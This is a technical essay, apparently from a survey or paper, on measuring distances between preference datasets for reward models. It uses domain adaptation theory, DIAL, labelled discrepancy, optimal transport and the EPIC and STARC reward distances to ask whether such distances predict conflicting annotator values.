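| Every label reversed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 30% of labels reversed | 0 | At least 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Code questions and wedding toasts | Close to 2 | Close to 0 | Anything from 0 to 1 |

A developer who ranked these pairs by input divergence would worry about the wedding toasts and wave through the file with every label reversed.

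Real datasets come close to both extremes. Ji and colleagues collected helpfulness and harmlessness labels for the same pairs of responses, so the input divergence between the two sets of preferences is 0. λ is at least the share of pairs on which the two labels favour different responses. At the other extreme, Bai and colleagues mixed their helpfulness and harmlessness data with human comparisons of article summaries, a very different task. Large reward models trained on the mixture lost no accuracy on either part.

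The text of a dataset also doesn't show what its labels mean. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to check the responses in two public datasets for safety. In PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4o-mini judged the chosen response unsafe in 82.2% of pairs. The label there marks the safer of two responses, and both may be harmful. In HH-RLHF, it judged the rejected response safe in 87.2% of pairs, since "rejected" can mean just less helpful, and the rejected response is sometimes a refusal. Only 11.8% of the 92,840 pairs had a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. A developer who pooled the two datasets as "safety data" would train a model toward refusal on some pairs and away from it on others, and comparing the texts alone would not reveal this.

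### How the joint error depends on the model

When two datasets contain different comparisons, a more flexible model can lower λ. Suppose annotators always prefer the longer response in a dataset of everyday requests and the shorter response in a dataset of dangerous requests. If H contains only two predictors, "prefer the longer response" and "prefer the shorter response", each is wrong about all of one dataset, so λ is 1. The two predictors disagree on every comparison in both datasets, so the HΔH-divergence is 0. With this H, the two datasets match as poorly as a dataset and a copy of it with every preference reversed.

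Adding a third predictor to H, "prefer the longer response unless the request is dangerous", lowers λ to 0 because this predictor gets everything right. But it agrees with "prefer the longer response" on every everyday request and disagrees with it on every dangerous one, so the HΔH-divergence rises to 2. The bound in Theorem 2 adds λ and half the divergence to the source error, so it equals the source error plus 1 both before and after the change. The bound is useless in both cases, even though a model trained on both datasets can now satisfy both.

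Adding predictors to H can only lower λ, which is a minimum over H, and can only raise the HΔH-divergence, which is a maximum over pairs from H. *The Role of Embedding Complexity in Domain-invariant Representations* (Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka, 2019) studies this tradeoff in neural networks and notes that a restrictive class can give a small divergence even for two domains with no inputs in common. Both quantities depend on the model class as well as the datasets, so a reported value means little without a description of that class.

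The trick of switching on the type of request works for any two datasets whose prompts a classifier can tell apart. Take the best reward model for each dataset, and let the classifier's guess about the prompt decide which one to use. The two responses in a comparison share a prompt, so this combination is itself a reward model. Compared with the separate models, it can lose accuracy only where the classifier guesses wrong. If the classifier has an error rate of e on a balanced sample, its error rates on the two datasets add up to 2e. As long as H contains the combination, this gives

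$$\text{excess joint error} \;\le\; 2e \;=\; 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\hat d,$$

where d̂ is the divergence estimated from the classifier. When the prompts are identical, e is 0.5 and the limit is 1, which is what the reversed copy reaches. When d̂ is 1.8, the limit is 0.1. For a flexible enough model, then, a large input divergence limits how badly two datasets can conflict, which is the reverse of what a developer would want from a warning sign.

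Language models have plenty of information for making this switch. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal features to identify which dataset a conversation came from, after removing dataset-specific markers and hiding the assistant's replies. With seven datasets to choose from, the classifier was right 53.3% of the time, against 14.3% by chance, and it recognised 86.0% of the HH-RLHF conversations. On three of the other datasets, accuracy rose somewhat with model size, from 69.7% using features from a 0.5-billion-parameter model to 73.8% using those from a 14-billion-parameter model.

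Bai and colleagues suspect that their reward models do something similar, first classifying the request and then scoring the response based on that classification. When they raised the weight on harmlessness data tenfold, a model with 13 million parameters lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness, while one with 52 billion lost only 1.5%. They also fitted a detector of unusual prompts to helpfulness data alone, and it identified harmful requests better when it used a larger model's features. Both results fit their explanation but don't confirm it, because larger models differ from smaller ones in many other ways.

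Even when a model satisfies both datasets this way, they don't determine how it will respond to prompts that resemble neither or mix features of both. It might treat a dangerous request phrased like an everyday one the way annotators preferred for everyday requests. Held-out comparisons from the two datasets wouldn't expose this. Similarly, Le and colleagues find that a held-out test from the source dataset measures whether a reward model learned that dataset's preferences, but only a test on another dataset can show whether those preferences remain useful when the prompts and response styles change.

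### Why the second dataset's labels are indispensable

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that no method can in general predict the second dataset's labels from its text and the first dataset's labels. Their learner receives labelled examples from the source and unlabelled examples from the target. They consider three conditions that might help it: a small HΔH-divergence, a small λ, and a labelling rule that gives any input the same label in the source and the target.

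Theorem 2 implies that a small divergence and a small λ are together enough for the learner to do well on the target. If either is missing, an unchanged labelling rule is not enough. In that case, for any learner and any sample sizes, there is a target on which, at least half the time, the learner's error is 50% or more, no better than a coin toss.

The divergence can be small even when λ is large. Suppose 200 evenly spaced points on a line alternate between target and source, with every target point labeled 1 and every source point labeled 0. H contains the threshold predictors, which output 1 to the left of some cutoff and 0 to the right. Two of these predictors disagree only between their cutoffs, and any such interval contains nearly equal numbers of source and target points, so the HΔH-divergence is only 0.02. But no threshold can separate the alternating points, so λ is 0.99.

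No point in this example has two labels, so the labelling rule is technically the same in both domains. The same is true of almost any two text datasets. If they share hardly any comparisons, one rule can fit both, no matter how much the annotators' values differ.

The proof uses two labelling rules that agree on every source input and give opposite labels to every target input. The learner receives the same data under both rules, so it produces the same predictor. Its target errors under the two rules add up to 1, so at least one of them must be 0.5 or more. The same argument applies to forecasts of conflict. Any number that a developer computes from the first dataset's labels and the second dataset's text will be the same whether the second dataset agrees with the first or contradicts it.

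Ben-David, Luu and colleagues also use this idea to warn against the popular remedy of giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target. In one constructed task, reweighting cuts the target error from 1 to nearly 0. When they reverse the target labels but keep the inputs and source labels the same, reweighting raises the error from 0 to nearly 1. A developer who selects preference data for its resemblance to some target runs the same risk if nobody has checked the target's labels.

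These theorems show that an input divergence can't reliably predict conflict without a further assumption about values. But a developer with two preference datasets has labels for both, so the theorems leave open whether the developer can predict conflict.

### Making the inputs alike can create a conflict

Many domain adaptation methods train a network to produce features that look the same in both domains, in the hope that a predictor built on those features will transfer. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which this fails. The source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −1/2 have label 1. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 have label 1. A predictor that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 labels every input in both domains correctly.

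Moving the source inputs up by 1 and the target inputs down by 1 makes both fill the interval from 0 to 1, so every distance between the two sets of inputs falls to 0. But above 1/2, the source labels are now 1 and the target labels are 0, and below 1/2 they are reversed. At every point, any predictor is wrong about exactly one of the two domains, so its two errors add up to 1. One predictor could fit both domains before the shift, but they are now as incompatible as the reversed copy.

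Something similar could happen with preference data. If the features hide the difference between everyday and dangerous requests, there is no way to satisfy both groups of annotators.

Experiments on real data show milder versions of this problem. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and house numbers across datasets, while making the features of the source and target datasets alike. Accuracy on the target dataset rose within ten iterations and then slowly fell, even as accuracy on the source dataset kept improving. Chuang and colleagues moved a sentiment classifier from book reviews to reviews of kitchen products. As they added layers to the part of the network that computes the features, error on the kitchen reviews first fell and then rose. They attribute the rise to features flexible enough to match the two domains incorrectly, for instance by lining up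 positive reviews in one with negative reviews in the other.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the joint error of any predictor h that relies on such features:

$$\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T)\Big)^2.$$

Y_S and Y_T are the label distributions in the two domains, and Z_S and Z_T are the feature distributions. The Jensen-Shannon distance d_JS ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The theorem assumes that every input has one fixed label and that the label distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions. If 90% of labels are 1 in one domain and 10% are 1 in the other, and the feature distributions are identical, the joint error is at least 0.27.

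This limit is uninformative for preference data. When the two responses appear in random order, the label is 1 for half of the comparisons in every dataset. The distance between the label distributions is then 0, so the theorem guarantees only that the joint error is at least 0. The datasets can still conflict. In the example with the two intervals, the limit is also 0, but the actual joint error is 1.

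The limit would be informative if the responses in each pair were ordered differently. Suppose the developer always puts the more cautious response first, so that the label records whether annotators preferred caution. If they did in 80% of comparisons in one dataset and 20% in the other, any features that hide the difference between the datasets lead to a joint error of at least 0.14. But calculating those percentages requires preference labels from both datasets.

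### DIAL: matching inputs for reward models

Wu and Choudhury apply this approach to reward models in a method called DIAL. It needs a source dataset with preference labels and a target dataset with only prompts and responses. A language model turns each prompt and response into a list of features, which is passed to two small networks, a critic and a reward network. The critic learns to score texts so that the source and target averages are as far apart as possible, with a penalty for scores that change too fast. The gap between the averages estimates the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of features. The reward network learns to score the source's chosen responses above the rejected ones. Training adjusts the language model to improve the reward network's scoring while shrinking the critic's gap.

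This improved accuracy in several settings. Besides the rise from 0.621 to 0.661 on translated comparisons, average accuracy on a safety dataset rose from 0.845 to 0.920 when the method had only ten labelled comparisons and about 130,000 unlabelled examples. Accuracy also rose from 0.671 to 0.703 when the source was a formal rewrite of Reddit posts and the target was the original posts. In all three settings, source and target share a labelling rule by construction. The results are therefore good evidence that matching inputs can help when values are shared, but not evidence about datasets whose annotators want different things.

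Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that DIAL can fail. In a toy task, the model picks the odd one out from five foods, four of which belong to the same category. DIAL raised average accuracy on new categories from 0.318 to 0.559, where guessing would give 0.2. But if the source lists have four fruits and a vegetable, and the target lists have four vegetables and a fruit, the model could match the features of fruits to those of vegetables and still learn the wrong rule, "not a fruit". Both training objectives would look fine, as in the example with the two intervals.

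Besides assuming a shared reward function, the Wasserstein bound behind DIAL compares single responses, whereas a reward model's error depends on a pair. The proof in the appendix therefore averages the error over the alternatives a response might be paired with, and treats the result as a function of that response alone. It then uses the same function for both domains, which is valid only if each response is paired with the same alternatives in both.

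A small example shows what can happen otherwise. Suppose there is one prompt with four responses, and everyone agrees that A is best, followed by B, C and D. The source dataset compares A with B and C with D, while the target dataset compares A with C and B with D. Within each dataset, the two comparisons are equally common. Each response therefore makes up a quarter of both datasets, so the Wasserstein distance between single responses is 0, and the bound implies that the target error is no larger than the source error.

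A reward model could score C at 20, D at 15, A at 10 and B at 5. It would rank both source pairs correctly by 5 points, for an error of about 0.007, and both target pairs wrongly by 10 points, for an error of almost exactly 1. The bound therefore fails even though the two domains share a true reward function.

This could easily happen with safety data. Suppose A and B are refusals, and C and D are full answers. A dataset that compares only A with B and C with D doesn't show whether refusals or full answers are preferred. A second dataset might contain only comparisons between refusals and full answers.

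The proof can be repaired by comparing whole comparisons. The appendix already shows that the error on a comparison changes smoothly with its two responses, and from this it follows that

$$\varepsilon_T(r) \le \varepsilon_S(r) + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1(\nu_S, \nu_T),$$

where K again limits how fast the reward can change, and ν_S and ν_T are distributions over a prompt, its rejected response and its chosen response, in that order. This version doesn't need a shared reward function, because ν records which response won. For the file with every label reversed, the distance is above 0 even though the texts are identical. But it is no longer an input divergence, since nobody can put the rejected response first without the labels.

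### Where input distance is still useful

A defender of input divergences can reply that many pairs of datasets share a labelling rule, or nearly so. For example, a team might translate its data, or ask the same annotators to apply the same instructions to new topics. In these cases the main risk is that the text is unfamiliar to the model, and input distance is a reasonable measure of that.

Suh and Chang report some support for this. They trained user models, which imitate the human side of a conversation, on one dataset and tested them on another. Performance dropped more when the two datasets were easier to tell apart, so a developer could anticipate the drop before training. The evidence is indirect because user models learn from what people write, which has no preference labels that could conflict.

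They also matched conversations from pairs of datasets on the users' goals, topics, follow-up patterns and message lengths. Accuracy at telling the datasets apart fell by only 3.0 to 6.0 percentage points, to between 74.9% and 83.2%. Even two releases of the same chat collection could be told apart 62.8% of the time, which corresponds to a divergence of about 0.5. Much of the distance therefore comes from differences that are hard to name, and there is no particular reason to think they concern values.

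It is also hard to tell whether two datasets share values when the target dataset has no labels. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) examines this setting and defines domain shift as a change in style, topic or implicit preference criteria. If a model does worse after such a shift, the cause might be unfamiliar text or different preferences. More examples of the new text might fix the unfamiliarity, but they would not fix a difference in preferences.

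Even where the annotators agree, a large input distance makes a model trained on only one of the datasets less likely to do well on the other. But it also makes it easier for a flexible model trained on both datasets to tell them apart and fit both.

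## Which distances take the preference labels into account?

A distance can reveal conflict between two preference datasets only if reversing the labels in one dataset changes the distance. This depends first on how the developer represents a comparison.

Pooling every response from a dataset, chosen and rejected alike, discards the labels. Ordered triples of prompt, chosen response and rejected response keep them, as in the repaired version of Wu and Choudhury's bound. A more compact option is the difference vector

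$$v = \phi(x, y_w) - \phi(x, y_l),$$

where φ(x, y) is a list of features that a language model computes from a prompt and a response. Reversing the label turns v into −v. A linear reward model scores a response as w · φ(x, y), so it ranks a comparison correctly exactly when w · v is positive. For such models, the difference vectors contain everything that affects accuracy.

Averaging the vectors can hide a conflict. Suppose the annotators of dataset A prefer caution on dangerous requests and directness on everyday ones, while the annotators of dataset B prefer the opposite. If both kinds of request are equally common, the average vector may be close to zero in both datasets, even though the datasets conflict on every comparison.

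Ordered triples and difference vectors also reflect differences in the text. To isolate the effect of the labels, a developer can compute the Wasserstein distance twice, once with the chosen response first and once with each pair in random order. Shuffling can't increase the distance if the cost of moving one triple onto another stays the same when the responses in both are swapped. The drop therefore measures what the labels contribute. For example, suppose one response in every pair is one unit more cautious than the other, and annotators prefer the cautious one in every pair in A but in only 70% of pairs in B. The distance between the difference vectors is 0.6 before shuffling, because 30% of A's vectors have to move from +1 to −1 to match B's, and 0 afterward.

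### Disagreement on shared comparisons

When two datasets contain the same comparisons, the simplest distance is the average difference between their labels:

$$\Delta(A,B) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\,|f_A(z) - f_B(z)|.$$

Here f_A(z) is the share of A's annotators who would prefer the first response in comparison z, and f_B(z) is the corresponding share of B's annotators.

This is the label term in Theorem 1 of Ben-David and colleagues. With identical inputs, the divergence term in that theorem is zero, so a predictor's error on B is at most its error on A plus Δ. The triangle inequality also gives a lower limit:

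$$\Delta - \varepsilon_A(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_B(h) \;\le\; \Delta + \varepsilon_A(h).$$

If Δ is 0.30 and a model has an error of 0.05 on A, its error on B must be between 0.25 and 0.35. A distance needs to give a lower limit like this on the error on B to serve as a warning sign, and no input divergence can give one.

Estimating f_A and f_B requires several labels per comparison. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four datasets that have them and counts a tie as half a vote for each response, so three votes for one response, one for the other and one tie give the first a share of 0.7. In one of the datasets, PersonalLLM, the votes come from ten reward models instead of people. With few votes, the estimate of Δ is too high. If two groups of five annotators were drawn from the same population, 70% of whom prefer the first response, their shares would still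 differ by about 0.22 on average.

The larger obstacle is finding shared comparisons. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that prompts shared between users are useful for studying conflict. But users who share a prompt may have chosen between different responses, in which case their labels aren't directly comparable.

Some researchers instead use the correlation between two sets of scores. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025), which studies image preferences, reports that the human label had a correlation of 0.13 with one automatic scorer and 0.10 with another. Correlations this close to zero mean that the scores are nearly unrelated to the human label. If they were opposed to it, the correlations would be strongly negative.

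### Excess joint error

The excess joint error doesn't require shared comparisons. It measures how much accuracy a developer gives up by using one model for both datasets instead of a separate model for each:

$$X(A,B) = \min_{h \in H}\big[\varepsilon_A(h) + \varepsilon_B(h)\big] - \min_{h \in H}\varepsilon_A(h) - \min_{h \in H}\varepsilon_B(h).$$

Suppose separate reward models reach errors of 0.28 on A and 0.30 on B, and the best shared model reaches 0.33 on A and 0.36 on B. The joint error λ is 0.33 + 0.36 = 0.69. The separate models' errors add up to 0.58, or 84% of λ. That part comes from noisy labels and the limits of the model class, and it would remain if the developer never combined the datasets. The excess joint error is 0.69 − 0.58 = 0.11.

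By the definition of X, if a predictor in H has an error on B within η of the lowest possible, its error on A must be at least X − η above the lowest possible there. In the example, if sequential training brings a model's error on B to 0.31, its error on A must be at least 0.28 + 0.11 − 0.01 = 0.38.

On shared comparisons, X is a less strict measure of disagreement than Δ. Suppose 90% of A's annotators and 60% of B's prefer the same response. Then Δ is 0.30, but X is 0 because one predictor can match both majorities. If the shares are 70% and 40%, Δ is still 0.30, but X is 0.20 because the majorities now differ. X therefore measures conflict over which response should win and leaves out differences in how strongly each group prefers it.

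Estimating X takes three training runs: one on A, one on B and one on an equally weighted mixture. The estimate will be too large if the shared model trains badly. It will be too small if the separate models train badly, perhaps because each sees only half as much data, and it may even be negative, which the true value cannot be. With 2,000 held-out comparisons from each dataset, sampling error alone adds roughly ±0.04 of uncertainty in the example, or less if all three models are tested on the same comparisons.

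X's main weakness is that it is near zero for any two datasets whose prompts a flexible model can tell apart. A small X shows that some model satisfies both datasets, but training on one of them may not produce that model, as the two parts of HH-RLHF suggest.

### Cross-evaluation

A developer can test this more directly by training a reward model on one dataset and scoring it on the other. Write ĥ_A and ĥ_B for the models trained on A and B. The cross-evaluation gap is

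$$G(A \to B) = \varepsilon_B(\hat h_A) - \varepsilon_B(\hat h_B).$$

G(A → B) usually differs from G(B → A), because a broad dataset may prepare a model for a narrow one but not the other way around. When a reward model gives both responses the same score, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts the answer as half right.

Cross-evaluation requires training fewer models than estimating the excess joint error, X. Seven datasets need seven reward models, whereas estimating X for all 21 pairs needs another 21 shared models. The best model for A is one candidate for the shared model, so if the reward models for A and B are each the best in H for their own dataset, X can't exceed the cross-evaluation gap in either direction. A small gap in either direction therefore rules out much conflict of the kind X measures, although a large gap doesn't establish that there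 is conflict.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) report a test of this kind. They trained linear reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets, using features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then tested all the models on comparisons from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset, with labels from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2.

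| Training data | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 82.2% | 8.96 |
| SHP | 78.4% | 15.14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 74.8% | 0.85 |
| HH-RLHF | 74.0% | 3.30 |

The gap for HH-RLHF is about 8 percentage points. Pukdee et al. explain it using connectivity, which is low when two scoring functions can agree on the training comparisons and still differ greatly on the test responses. Connectivity doesn't depend on which response won, so it measures how well the training data covers the test responses, not whether the annotators agree. The two safety datasets have the lowest connectivity and the lowest accuracy, so at least part of their gap probably comes from poor coverage. Accuracy only loosely tracks connectivity, since PKU-SafeRLHF has lower connectivity than HH-RLHF but slightly higher accuracy. The test labels also reflect a single reward model's preferences.

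Scoring two preference datasets with the same judge can't replace comparing their labels directly. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) annotates several open DPO datasets with reward scores, which helps filter out poor examples. But if two sets of labels on the same response pairs each agree with a judge 75% of the time, they could disagree with each other on anywhere from 0% to 50% of the pairs.

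*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) comes closer to testing whether mismatch predicts behaviour. It uses one reward model to guide a language model's output and another, trained on different human preferences, to evaluate the result. The gain from guidance was smaller for the pair of reward models that disagreed more, as measured by the share of response pairs they ranked differently and by two similar statistics. The result is encouraging, but it involves only a few reward models, and the guidance is applied during generation without changing the language model's parameters.

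### The labelled discrepancy

The discrepancy of Mansour and colleagues compares how often pairs of predictors disagree in two domains, without using either domain's labels. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, replace one predictor in each pair with the true labels:

$$\mathrm{disc}_{\mathcal{Y}}(A,B) = \sup_{h \in H}\,\big|\varepsilon_A(h) - \varepsilon_B(h)\big|.$$

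disc_Y(A, B) bounds how much any model's error can change from one dataset to the other, so ε_B(h) is at most ε_A(h) + disc_Y(A, B). Unlike Theorem 2, this bound has no λ. It is also tight, because predictors in H can come arbitrarily close to the limit. Mohri and Muñoz Medina developed this discrepancy for data that changes over time, and their bound contains the average discrepancy between the training distributions and the test distribution. If half the training examples come from A and half from B, and the developer tests on A, that average is half of disc_Y(A, B).

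For reward models, there is a simple way to estimate it. Reversing a reward model's scores turns every right answer into a wrong one, so an error of ε becomes 1 − ε. Let B̄ be a copy of B with every label reversed. As long as H contains the reversal of each of its predictors,

$$\mathrm{disc}_{\mathcal{Y}}(A,B) = 1 - \min_{h \in H}\big[\varepsilon_A(h) + \varepsilon_{\bar B}(h)\big].$$

The developer can therefore train one model on A together with B with its labels reversed, add the model's error rates on the two sets, and subtract the sum from 1. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) uses a one-sided discrepancy, which omits the absolute value. The two versions are equal for reward models, because reversing a model's scores changes the sign of the difference between its errors on A and B.

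This calculation also shows that the labelled discrepancy can be large even when annotators agree. In the earlier pair of datasets, with code questions and wedding toasts, all the annotators prefer the response that does what the user asked. But a flexible model can learn to prefer good answers about code and bad wedding toasts, so the labelled discrepancy is close to 1, even though nobody would train such a model. The excess joint error for the same pair and the same model is close to 0. As models become better at telling datasets apart, the labelled discrepancy approaches 1 and the excess joint error approaches 0, whether or not the annotators agree.

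Crammer, Kearns and Wortman (2008) use a table of disparities between many data sources to decide which sources to pool when learning a model of one of them. Adding a source provides more data but also brings in labels that may not fit the target. They bound the loss from using every source within a given disparity of the target, and recommend the set of sources that minimises this bound. They avoid the word "distance" because some of their measures don't satisfy the formal definition. Ben-David and colleagues describe the setup as one in which every source has the same distribution of inputs but its own labelling function. That would suit several groups of annotators rating a common pool of responses. The method needs the disparities as an input, so with preference data someone would first have to measure how much the groups disagree on shared comparisons.

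### The optimal transport dataset distance

Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, wanted to compare labelled datasets without training a model, even when the labels have nothing in common, as with pictures of animals and pictures of digits. They represent each label c by α_c, the distribution of the inputs that carry it. The cost of moving one labelled input onto another combines the distance between the inputs with the Wasserstein distance between their labels' distributions:

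$$d\big((z,c),(z',c')\big) = \Big(d(z,z')^p + W_p^p(\alpha_c, \alpha_{c'})\Big)^{1/p},$$

where p is at least 1. The dataset distance is the lowest average cost of moving one whole dataset onto the other. To make the computation practical, Alvarez-Melis and Fusi approximate each label's distribution by a Gaussian, which gives a simple formula for the distance between labels. They prove that the result is a proper metric on inputs paired with label distributions, and they report that it correlates well with how hard transfer is across several kinds of classification task.

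The method has a serious flaw for preference data, because it doesn't depend on what the labels are called. If two datasets contain the same animal pictures, but one labels cats "0" and dogs "1" and the other does the reverse, the method correctly gives a distance of 0. But it also gives 0 for a preference dataset and a copy with every label reversed. The comparisons labelled 1 in the original are exactly those labelled 0 in the copy, so these two labels have identical distributions. The method can therefore match every comparison to its own copy at zero distance, and although it uses the labels, it treats datasets with opposite preferences as identical.

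*Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) speeds up the computation by projecting inputs and labels onto single numbers, but it still represents each label as a distribution over inputs, so it has the same problem. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi note that a developer who knows how labels relate can define the distance between them directly. For preferences, that means adding a fixed distance when matching a comparison labelled 1 to one labelled 0. Using ordered triples or difference vectors also solves the problem, because the order of the responses then records the preference.

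*RoVRM* (2024) applies optimal transport to gradients, the directions in which each example would change a model's parameters. Gradients depend on the preference labels, since reversing a preference reverses the direction. *RoVRM* uses the distances between gradients to select helpful text-only preference data for training a reward model that also handles images, but doesn't test whether a large distance predicts the loss of a behaviour.

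### Distances between reward functions

A developer can also train a reward model on each dataset and compare the two models' scores. Subtracting the raw scores would be misleading, because they can differ widely even when both models rank all responses the same way, for example if one model's scores are always twice the other's.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance to remove such differences. EPIC first puts each reward function into a standard form that removes "potential shaping", meaning changes to the rewards that never alter which policy is best. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as a language model's rule for choosing responses. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards, which makes their scales irrelevant.

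Gleave and colleagues had robots and games in mind. For a chatbot that gives one response per prompt, the natural counterpart of the standard form is to subtract each prompt's average reward. The correlation is then the same as the correlation between the two models' score differences, taken over independently drawn pairs of responses y and y′ to the same prompt:

$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}, \qquad \rho = \mathrm{corr}\big(r_A(x,y) - r_A(x,y'),\; r_B(x,y) - r_B(x,y')\big).$$

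The distance is 0 when ρ is 1, about 0.71 when the rewards are unrelated and 1 when they are exact opposites. A distance of 0.7 therefore means that the two reward models have little in common, not that they are 70% opposed.

EPIC bounds regret, the reward lost under r_A by following the policy that is best for r_B. The regret is at most the EPIC distance multiplied by several factors, including a coverage constant K. To keep K small, the developer must compute the distance on a distribution that includes the responses the optimal policies would produce, with comparable probability. This is hard to achieve for language models. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so K would be enormous under uniform coverage. If the developer uses an existing dataset, K is not finite when an optimal policy can produce a response that the dataset doesn't contain.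 *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) raises a similar concern about accuracy. RLHF applies the reward model to the language model's own responses, so accuracy measured on very different responses may be misleading.

The bound is also one-sided. A small EPIC distance guarantees low regret, but a large one doesn't guarantee high regret. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, addressed this with a family of standardised reward comparison metrics. A STARC metric puts each reward function into a standard form c(R), divides it by its size and measures the distance between the results:

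$$d(R_A,R_B) = m\!\left(\frac{c(R_A)}{n(c(R_A))},\; \frac{c(R_B)}{n(c(R_B))}\right).$$

Here n measures size and m measures distance. Suppose someone moves from one policy to another that R_B rates at least as highly. The worst-case regret is the most that such a move can cost under R_A. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for positive constants L and U,

$$L\, d(R_A,R_B) \;\le\; \frac{\text{worst-case regret under } R_A}{\max_\pi J_A(\pi) - \min_\pi J_A(\pi)} \;\le\; U\, d(R_A,R_B),$$

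where J_A(π) is the expected total reward of policy π under R_A. Any other metric with both guarantees can differ from a STARC metric by at most constant factors. They also show that EPIC has no upper bound of this form, because its own bound grows with the size of the reward function, which can be large even when all policies earn similar totals.

This is the closest match in theory to sequential training, in which a second stage optimises one reward and may reduce another. But the lower bound only guarantees that some harmful change exists. Post-training starts from a particular model and penalises large changes, so it may never make the harmful one. Both distances also compare trained reward models, so errors in those models affect the result.

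In simulations with 49,152 pairs of reward functions, a STARC metric had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. The environments were tiny, with 32 states and four actions. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated distances were in the right order, but their values were wrong. For example, the estimated distance between two equivalent reward functions was about 0.90 instead of 0.

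Recent studies use EPIC mostly in control tasks. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends such distances where the true rewards are known, and *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses EPIC in that way to check reward models that judge images. Across two sets of simulated robot tasks, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found almost no rank correlation between a reward's EPIC distance from the reference reward and its benchmark score (−0.08 in one set and +0.08 in the other). If EPIC can fail to predict performance where the reference reward is known, it needs testing on preference data before anyone relies on it. No published study appears to compute EPIC or STARC between reward models trained on two preference datasets and check the result against a behavioural tradeoff.

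### When the datasets share no comparisons

Most pairs of public datasets have few comparisons in common, so a developer has to use models to predict how one dataset's annotators would have labelled the other's data. For example, the developer might train one reward model on dataset A and another on dataset B, then count how often the two pick different winners on B's comparisons. The count rises if the two groups of annotators want different things, but it also rises if the model trained on A generalises poorly to B's text. If that model's choices are random, it will disagree with B's model half the time, even if the annotators agree completely.

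*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) offers some evidence that models can fill in missing labels. It trains a reward model for each of several narrow preferences and checks whether two reward models agree on a comparison when the corresponding labels agree. The level of mismatch was generally low. However, the comparisons came from parts of one dataset, so the task was easier than extrapolating between datasets with different prompts and response styles.

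Accuracy well below 50% is a stronger sign of conflict than accuracy near 50%, because unfamiliar text alone should make a model's choices closer to random. But accuracy might also fall well below 50% without a conflict in values, for example if a reward model learns from A that longer responses are better and the better responses in B happen to be shorter. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) studies misleading patterns of this kind in reward models for images and text. One of its three datasets pairs standard responses with versions that contain deliberately added errors, another has labels from AI, and the third contains human corrections of a model's mistakes. A reward model could learn the traces of any of these procedures instead of a preference.

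The most reliable remedy is to ask A's annotators to label a random sample of B's comparisons. About 400 comparisons are enough to estimate how often their labels differ from B's, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. Labeling this sample costs a small fraction of what a full dataset would.

### How much distance comes from noise

Even two groups with identical preferences will give some different labels. If 70% of each group prefers the first response, one annotator from each group will disagree 42% of the time. The remedy is to subtract the disagreement within each group. Write c_A and c′_A for the labels of two different annotators from A, and c_B and c′_B for two from B. If all annotators label independently, then

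$$\Pr(c_A \neq c_B) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_A \neq c'_A) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_B \neq c'_B) = \mathbb{E}\,\big(f_A - f_B\big)^2.$$

When both shares are 70%, the left side is 0.42 − 0.42 = 0. When they are 70% and 30%, it is 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16, the square of their difference, 0.4. Two labels per comparison from each group are enough to estimate this squared difference without the upward bias that affects Δ.

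Distances that involve trained models need a similar baseline, because training adds randomness. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models independently on the same roughly 50,000 comparisons to study how much their scores vary. Reward models trained for similar aims can also score answers differently. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), several reward models ranked possible answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between two models was 0.55, so on average they ordered about 22% of pairs differently, assuming no ties.

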